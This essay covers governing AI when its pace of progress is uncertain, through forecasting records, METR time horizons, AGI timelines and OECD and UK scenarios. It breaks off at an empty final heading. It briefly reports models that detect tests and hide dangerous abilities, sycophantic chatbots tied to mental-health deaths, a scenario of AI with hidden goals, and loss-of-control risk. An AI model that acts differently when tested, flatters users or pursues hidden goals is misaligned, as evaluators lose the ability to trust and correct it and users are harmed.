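# Designing AI governance for uncertainty about the pace of AI progress

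## Why rules for AI depend on how fast it improves

AI governance is the laws, company policies and technical measures that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it depends on a guess about how fast AI will improve. A statute drafted this year will apply to systems that appear three or ten years from now, and a company's safety policy will apply to models its engineers have not yet designed. The rules will protect people too little if those systems are far more capable than the drafters expected, and will burden people with precautions against dangers that did not arise if the systems are much like today's.

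One simple rule for AI is that a person must approve each action it takes. Software companies have applied this rule to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with limited human input. A coding agent under this rule asks before it runs a command or changes a file. This works fairly well when an agent takes a handful of actions an hour. But if agents improve much faster than expected, one might work through the night, taking several hundred actions on a problem its supervisor could not have solved herself. She can still click "approve", but she has no time to read each request and may not understand the ones she reads. Part of this has already happened. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the company now uses an automated check by default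 on most of its plans.

The approval rule is an example of a control, meaning any rule or technical measure that limits, checks or records what an AI system or its developer does. Controls can also fail because progress is slow. Some people want a licensing regime like the one for medicines, under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. They usually want it because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Suppose a legislature passes such a law and capabilities then level off. Developers of ordinary products would still have to prove them safe, which is hard for any modern AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful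 behaviour. The regime would therefore hold back useful tools for years to guard against AGI that had not arrived.

### Deep uncertainty

It is hard to write rules to match the pace of AI progress because forecasters have a mixed record of predicting it. A flood insurer does not know which houses will flood, but it has decades of records and a method most of its competitors would accept. AI forecasters have neither. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Analysts call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

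The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, published four scenarios for AI up to 2030, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. It attached no probabilities to them and, as Xavier (2026) points out in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, judged the evidence too thin to rule any out. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar range, in which shortages of data or energy could slow progress, current rates could continue, or AI systems could begin to speed up AI research itself. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found that progress was rapid and in some areas accelerating. This makes a stall seem less plausible, although the trend so far can't be used to predict when it will end.

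According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), policymakers tend to handle uncertainty about the pace of AI progress badly in one of two ways. Either they can't agree on assumptions and so decide nothing, or they plan for a single future and the plan fails if things turn out differently.

### Slow law and slow evidence

Even with an accurate forecast, lawmakers would face what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law can. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

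Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. The Panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every four to seven months. Imagine a law that takes three years, drafted with agents in mind that can handle a one-hour task. With a doubling time of seven months, capability doubles about five times along the way, and the law takes effect among agents that handle 35-hour tasks, roughly a working week. With a doubling time of four months there are nine doublings and the figure is 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Two forecasters who differ by only three months on the doubling time therefore differ almost fifteenfold on what the law will meet. (The study covers software, and the trend could bend in either direction, so these are illustrations of compounding and nothing more.)

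Lawmakers can also misjudge how a technology will develop. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. Winter and Bullock (2026) give this example in *Radical Optionality*, an essay that argues against regulating AI heavily in advance. Some AI rules may already have this problem. They apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but developers have since found that they can improve performance by using more computation when the model answers, which a training threshold does not count.

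When new laws are slow to pass, governments stretch existing ones to cover new technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the US government does this with statutes written for other purposes and industries. They compare the result to a computer program full of hasty patches, where each new feature is harder to add than the last. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

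Others would slow the technology instead. Under "pacing", an idea circulating in Washington and San Francisco in late 2026, governments would choose how fast frontier AI develops and slow it when institutions fall behind. If pacing worked, governments could set the speed of progress instead of having to predict it. But a government drafting rules today can't count on that. Leicht (2026), who is sympathetic to the idea, concedes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knows what pacing would involve in practice.

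Passing laws faster would solve only part of the problem, because lawmakers would still need to know what to put in them. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

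One reason for the slowness is that developers keep private much of what they know about what went into a model and how it performed in internal tests. Another is that tests before release are a poor guide to how a model behaves afterwards. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also now tell a test from real use, so evaluators may miss a dangerous ability even when they look for it.

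The Panel's version of the dilemma gives more weight to the danger of waiting, since the evidence may arrive too late to use. Winter and Bullock give reasons to worry about both acting early and waiting. Regulatory regimes are hard to change once in place, so early mistakes are difficult to correct. But recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

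### Two ways of being wrong

A forecast can underestimate or overestimate the pace of AI progress, and each error damages the rules based on the forecast in a different way.

| | Underestimate: progress is faster than forecast | Overestimate: progress is slower than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Safeguards lag behind what systems can do | Attention goes to remote dangers and away from present harms |
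| **Cost** | Damage from incidents, then hurried and heavy rules | Compliance costs and lost benefits, with little danger averted |
| **Public trust** | Falls when companies obey the rules and people get hurt anyway | Falls when warnings do not come true |
| **Changing course** | Little time left, and no trained staff to use it | Rules have hardened, and firms and agencies have organised around them |

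The safety row follows *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a paper on the risk that AI systems escape human control. Overestimating that risk may divert regulators from more immediate and measurable harms, and underestimating it may leave mitigation lagging behind AI capabilities. On trust, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* supports the left-hand cell by arguing that confidence in governance declines when policies meet their own compliance standards and still fail. The right-hand cell is more of a guess, though a reasonable one. People who have experienced a false alarm will probably be slower to respond to the next one.

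Overestimating how fast AI will improve can lead to rules that do serious harm by delaying useful technology. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power. Overregulation arguably kept cheap, clean electricity off the market, and they think air pollution that this electricity would have prevented has likely cut short hundreds of thousands of lives. One can dispute how much of that to blame on regulators, but delay can kill people, and these deaths are harder to notice than those in an accident. An underestimate differs in that some of its consequences may be impossible to reverse, while a legislature can repeal a bad statute, however slowly.

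The same rule can be too strict at first and too lax later. When agents were weak, they could do little harm, so requiring approval for every small command was often excessive. The requests interrupted people's work, and users learned to click through them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By the time agents improved and their commands could do more harm, users already had this habit. The early strictness had helped make the later approvals careless, so a designer can't assume that a rule that starts out too strict will at least be safe.

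### Capability, adoption and harm

People who say that AI is moving fast may be talking about capability (what the systems can do), adoption (how widely people and organisations use them, and for what) or harm (the damage that results). These can change at very different speeds, so a forecast of one is a poor substitute for a forecast of another.

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how far adoption could lag behind capability. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. They also estimate that the framing of the questions shifts answers by ten to fifteen years, so framing may explain part of the 69-year gap but not most of it.

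Adoption has been quick by historical standards but very uneven. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week by mid-2026, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT, while the Panel estimates that the web took about fifteen years to reach a billion users. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population used AI in some countries, but that the rate probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Inside organisations, a better model may change little by itself. Xavier, writing about government offices, argues that the benefits depend on new routines, usable data and clear responsibility.

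Harm does not reliably follow either capability or adoption. A criminal can get help with a cyberattack as soon as a model is capable enough, even if nobody else has adopted it. Mass unemployment would require employers to reorganise their work, which could take decades. Some harm needs no further progress in AI. The Panel links chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their beliefs to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and the number of such cases could grow as more people use existing chatbots.

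The speed that matters for a rule therefore depends on the harm it addresses. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should respond to what systems can do, while workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs and productivity. A government that used one measure of AI progress for both would probably act too late on cyberattacks or too early on unemployment.

### What it takes for governance to remain adequate

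Nobody knows how fast AI will improve, so it makes sense to judge governance by how well it would work at different rates of progress. It should protect people if progress is fast and impose only a tolerable burden if progress is slow. It also needs a way to tighten or loosen rules that don't fit the actual pace before the mismatch causes serious damage.

The first two requirements conflict. Strict licensing might protect well enough but cost too much, and leaving everything to the market does the reverse. A fixed rule in between can easily fall short on both, which is why the ability to change rules matters so much. Xavier asks for governance that stays usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on heavy regulation for now and spend freely on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They accept that most of this would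 be redundant if AI reached a plateau, but consider the waste worthwhile.

Their proposal does well on cost and on the capacity to change. It is weaker on protection, because a government with good information and ample powers must still act in time, and the pacing problem is a reason to doubt that it will. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If those forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before many of the institutions are built, and people would have to rely on whatever controls were already in force.

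## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, at least on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They have been worse at predicting AI's effects on the world than at predicting benchmark scores.

### Two tests of forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people answered 172 forecasting questions. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that now have known answers. Four of the 38 concerned how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four an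 average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

The same forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology, so their AI forecasts don't show that they underestimate technology in general. The median expert expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million. The four AI results also have much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

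Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend algorithm. The choice of questions happened to favor the algorithms somewhat, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, anyone who bases plans on a forecast that departs from the trend should be able to explain why it does.

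A second test covered a single year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 did. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
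| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This record is much better than the tournament's, though these forecasters had to predict only one year ahead. Their largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

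The same people were less accurate about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological and similar weapons, but OpenAI did so. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Most rules are meant to limit harm, so these errors matter more to someone designing rules than the accurate forecasts about FrontierMath.

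Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even this group, which probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, underestimated revenue by half.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts now rest on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

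The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

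*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. It reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models had managed about one hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

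*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. That is faster than the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN's scientific panel cited in July, and about twice as fast as the long-run rate. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for solving tasks. The slowdown had not appeared by November, but the forecast period runs through 2027.

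### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they resemble work for a new contractor more than the daily work of someone who knows the project. They also cover only a few fields. One of the measure's main developers wrote for METR (2026) in January that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an AI must use a computer by looking at the screen. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work, and some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

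Progress also looks slower where success is a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one such task in METR's November tests asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This fits an earlier finding by Epoch AI, which detected an acceleration on three measures of AI capability but warned that those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply.

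Results from real work are even less favorable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

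A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every 3.6 months, AI's performance on real work would lag its performance on the benchmark by roughly 18 months. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more serious, because it would mean AI is improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. Even so, METR's tasks may be a fair guide to the danger from AI-assisted hacking, since hackers can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

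Estimates of individual models' time horizons are also very imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The trend is more certain than the estimate for any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

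A steady doubling time for task length still doesn't show that AI is improving steadily, because equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no available scale measures capability in equal units, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. If so, whether AI seems to be improving exponentially or hitting a wall depends partly on the choice of scale.

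### A law that takes two years

Despite these faults, the time horizon helps show how widely the plausible futures differ. Suppose a legislature starts work now on a law for AI agents and takes two years to pass it. The best public models now have a horizon of about 27 hours, or three and a half working days.

- If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 6.7 times in two years and reach about 2,700 hours, or some 16 months of full-time work.
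- If it doubles every seven months, it will double 3.4 times and reach about 290 hours, a little under two months of work.
- If progress stalls, it will still be 27 hours.

The starting figure matters much less here than the growth rate. If 27 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, then at the current pace agents would reach any given level about four months earlier or later than expected. Mistaking a seven-month doubling time for a 3.6-month one would make the final figure wrong by a factor of nine.

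The figure could also be higher than 2,700 hours, since the doubling time has already shortened and could shorten again if AI speeds up AI research. But the number stops having a clear meaning long before it gets that high, because most projects that take people months involve working with others, and the tasks behind the original trend were all self-contained. A drafter should probably read "2,700 hours" as "agents that can carry out large projects with little help" and not try to be more exact.

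### Forecasters who changed their minds

Professional forecasters of this measure have often had to revise their forecasts, both up and down. In 2025, some expected faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but less than in the fast case he had considered.

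In 2026 most errors were instead underestimates of progress. In late April the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel of experts and superforecasters how long the best 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model. Most of the growth that the panel had expected over about eight months happened in under three weeks.

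In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. That one result was weak evidence that her forecast was wrong, because its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. By November the best public models had reached 27 hours. Her January forecast now looks fairly accurate, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then.

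The best-known revisions concern *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence, all in 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and by August their group, the AI Futures Project, estimated 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them.

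Kokotajlo and Lifland also revised their forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. Over 2025, Kokotajlo's median slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought these dates forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030, largely because time horizons were growing faster than the two men had assumed. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had thought *AI 2027* far-fetched, moved their date for a similar milestone only from 2032 to 2031 in their *AI 2027 Update* (2026).

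The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

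Outsiders can't easily judge how far to follow them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The estimate is still a serious warning, since few outsiders have seen so much of a company's internal evidence. But the model's August version missed so badly that there is also reason to doubt the precise dates from its November version, which could be too early or too late.

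### Why the experts' dates are decades apart

Other experts expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the same spring survey that included the time-horizon question. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. However, the institute and the AI Futures Project were forecasting different things.

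| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | Most of the panel agrees that a system on sale beats 90% of professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, middle half 2039–2065, if before 2100 (superforecasters' median: 2047) |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
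| Lifland and colleagues: top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Some of the gap comes from these definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to excel in only one line of work. The panel's AGI must be on sale at a reasonable price, and most of the panel must agree that it exists, so a company could have such a system for years before it counted. The forecasts also depend on different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. The panel's dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, and including it would push the median back to roughly 2057.

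Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, however. Lifland and colleagues' milestone is harder in one respect, because it requires AI to beat top experts rather than 90% of professionals, yet they expect it sooner. Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of existing fully remote jobs, and their medians were very far apart.

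Forecasts of advanced AI differ partly because forecasters disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is decades away, because the scores may reveal little about what remains to be done. The forecasting models also depend on guesses. In the AI Futures Project's model, a single setting determines whether the growth of time horizons will speed up, and by how much. METR noted in a January post that changing this setting could move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there was little data on what the setting should be.

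Past accuracy has not yet shown which forecasters to believe. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

### Planning on a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that planners should spread their expectations over many years instead of trying to decide which camp is right, partly because so many well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe they see things more clearly than most of those people. Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress) is 2038, and his 80% interval runs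 from three to 100 years away.

He also shows that forecasters known for predicting early dates are less certain than they sound. When he wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% during later ones. On that forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but he and his colleagues still see a substantial chance that such AI will not arrive before 2028.

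Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, which probably won't happen until the changes are already under way. He wants governments to put extra effort into preparing for early arrival, because the world will be least ready then. But he thinks specialists in AI risk may already be focusing too much on early arrival and neglecting work that takes years to produce results, such as building a field of research or training people.

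One reply to Ord accepts the wide range but concludes that most of these specialists should still aim at short timelines, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because it is easier to plan for a world like today's. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, whereas a twenty-year project is of little use if AI arrives in three years.

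This is persuasive for much research and preparation. A team that learns to test dangerous models this year will still know how in 2040. It is less persuasive for binding rules such as strict licensing, which would keep costing firms money if progress stalled. Ord also warns that people who name an early date can lose credibility once it has passed.

### Choosing a planning range

A planning range is the set of speeds, or dates, at which a rule has to work tolerably well. It should cover the whole period from now until somebody can realistically change the rule, including the time it takes to pass the rule. The length of this period affects the width of the range more than any forecast does. If the slow case is a stall and the fast case is a doubling every 3.6 months, the two are tenfold apart after one year and a hundredfold apart after two. A legislature that can act in half the time can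 therefore plan for a much narrower range.

For forecasts a few years ahead, the trend in the relevant capability is a good starting point, since the tournament's forecasters could not beat one. The range should run from no progress at all to at least the fastest recent rate, with the long-run rate in between. Over longer periods the trend becomes meaningless, and it is better to pool dates from groups that disagree. Pooling the forecasts above gives a range for AGI from about 2027 to well after 2065. A range this wide rules out plans that work only if AGI is far off, as well as plans that work only if it is close. Governments that have published AI scenarios can check whether those scenarios reach both ends.

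In 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by about a year and a half in one quarter, and most of the growth that a panel of experts had expected over eight months arrived in under three weeks. These events suggest that a forecast range is too narrow if a change of that size would put the new central estimate outside it.

A forecast that gives a single date instead of a range is plainly a bad one. A policy drafter who relies on "AGI by 2030" has no guidance for what to do if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and most people will treat the year as a deadline even if the forecaster meant it as a median. A date without a definition of AGI is just as bad, because the term could refer to an AI that does research inside one company or to one that any business can afford.

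Relying on one metric can mislead a regulator even when its findings are sound. In November 2026, a regulator who watched only METR's time horizon would have seen very fast progress, while one who watched only Epoch's tests on real work would have seen that no model was yet good enough to employ. It is therefore risky to make a time horizon the only condition for bringing a legal duty into force.

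The last sign is that all the forecasts come from one kind of person. A ministry that had consulted only superforecasters in 2022 would have planned on a 2.3% chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. If it now consulted only the AI Futures Project, it might draft every rule for 2027, based on evidence it could not inspect.

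## Testing a proposed rule against slow, steady and fast progress

A planning range covers the speeds of progress that a rule has to cope with. Drafters still have to work out what the rule would do at each speed, which is hard to do in their heads, especially for a future they don't expect. It helps to write down a few sharply different scenarios and estimate how well the rule and its main alternatives would work in each. Drafters can use existing scenarios or write their own.

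### The OECD's four futures

The OECD's February 2026 scenarios are the easiest to reuse because they differ mainly in speed. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of scenario, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed evidence available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine technical experts, and an OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The experts mostly expected something like "slows" or "continues" by 2030. But all of them thought a much wider range was plausible, and the paper gives no probabilities.

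Hobbs and colleagues made the classes concrete by extrapolating METR's time horizons differently for each one. In 2025 the best AI system had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 137 minutes, and this task length had been doubling every seven months.

| Class | Assumption | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
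| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The days in this table are 24 hours long. In the paper, a month is 43,830 minutes, so the 24 days are 576 hours of work, or more than three months in an ordinary job. A drafter who read them as eight-hour days would set the "continues" class at a third of the correct number of hours.

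The fast class is the vaguest. Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure they call relatively arbitrary. Their accelerated future would arrive in 2027 if the figure were 30%, and in 2034 if it were 3%.

Abilities may also improve at different rates, so each class has variants. In one variant, AI does very well at digital work but remains poor at physical tasks. Someone drafting rules for delivery robots should probably test that variant first.

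### The UK's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five futures across three speeds of AI progress. In both slow futures, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. Security measures contain most of the harm in "Slow Burn". In "Open Frontier", freely downloadable models have nearly caught up with the best ones, and malicious use is widespread because attackers generally outpace defenders.

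In the two steady futures, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. People stay involved in most work in "Augmented Growth", while AI displaces a large share of office workers in "Transformation Economy". In the only fast future, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading systems have hidden goals that nobody meant to give them.

The two slow futures in the set are the most useful for someone writing a safety rule. A rule that tightens only when the best models become much more capable might do no harm in Slow Burn and fail in Open Frontier, even though progress is equally slow in both. Testing the rule only against different speeds would not reveal this difference.

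The office's method can also be used to build a set of scenarios from scratch. In 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, it chose five factors that were important and very uncertain, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It threw out the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, it rewrote every scenario, separated job losses from adoption to make six factors, and added Augmented Growth for balance.

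A regulator could repeat this on a smaller scale. It should choose factors that affect whether its rule works. For a rule on AI agents, these might be the pace of progress, how far open models lag behind the best ones, and how reliably agents obey their operators.

The UK scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. Officials should then ask what in each future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would need to start, stop or change now. The Government Office for Science also suggests adding shocks, such as companies and governments agreeing on safety checks that then fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in all its uses. Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios allow for a stall caused by policy, so anyone using them to test a law that slows AI down should make sure that the baseline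 doesn't already include the law's effects.

The UK health department kept only the three futures with highly capable AI from the full set, reasoning that the question for health care was how to use such systems, not whether they would exist. That is reasonable for finding out how hospitals would cope with disruption, but it can't show whether the department is about to spend too much on preparing for AI that arrives late.

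### Progress since publication

AI has already passed the slowest OECD future, at least in software. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, about six times the maximum in that stalled future. The "slows" class reaches 48 hours in mid-2030. Models are now less than one doubling short of that level and would pass it in about three months at the current pace.

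Progress so far has been faster than even the OECD's fast class. From a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, the paper's assumptions imply about ten hours in November 2026 if progress continued and about 11 if it accelerated. This faster progress may be partly because AI is now helping to build AI.

The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks since 2025. When it rebuilt the test in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer. Even if the 27 hours were too high by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure would be about 12 hours, which is well above the stalled future and about level with the fast one.

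The scenario in which progress stalls has proved more accurate for work whose quality is hard to check. In that scenario, people write detailed prompts, supply context and review the results. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

The UK's slow futures have a different problem, because they make sense only if progress slows sooner than described. Even their lowest level of capability is well above today's, and progress in them slows only after 2028. But at the current rate, AI would complete month-long software tasks by about September 2027, and even at the old seven-month rate it would do so by mid-2028. The UK set reserves tasks of that length for its steady futures.

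This doesn't rule out a plateau, which could begin tomorrow, but it does mean that a drafter should start the slow future from what AI can do today. The drafter can take the speeds from the planning range and the details that matter for a particular rule, such as the strength of open models, from the UK set.

### Robust Decision Making

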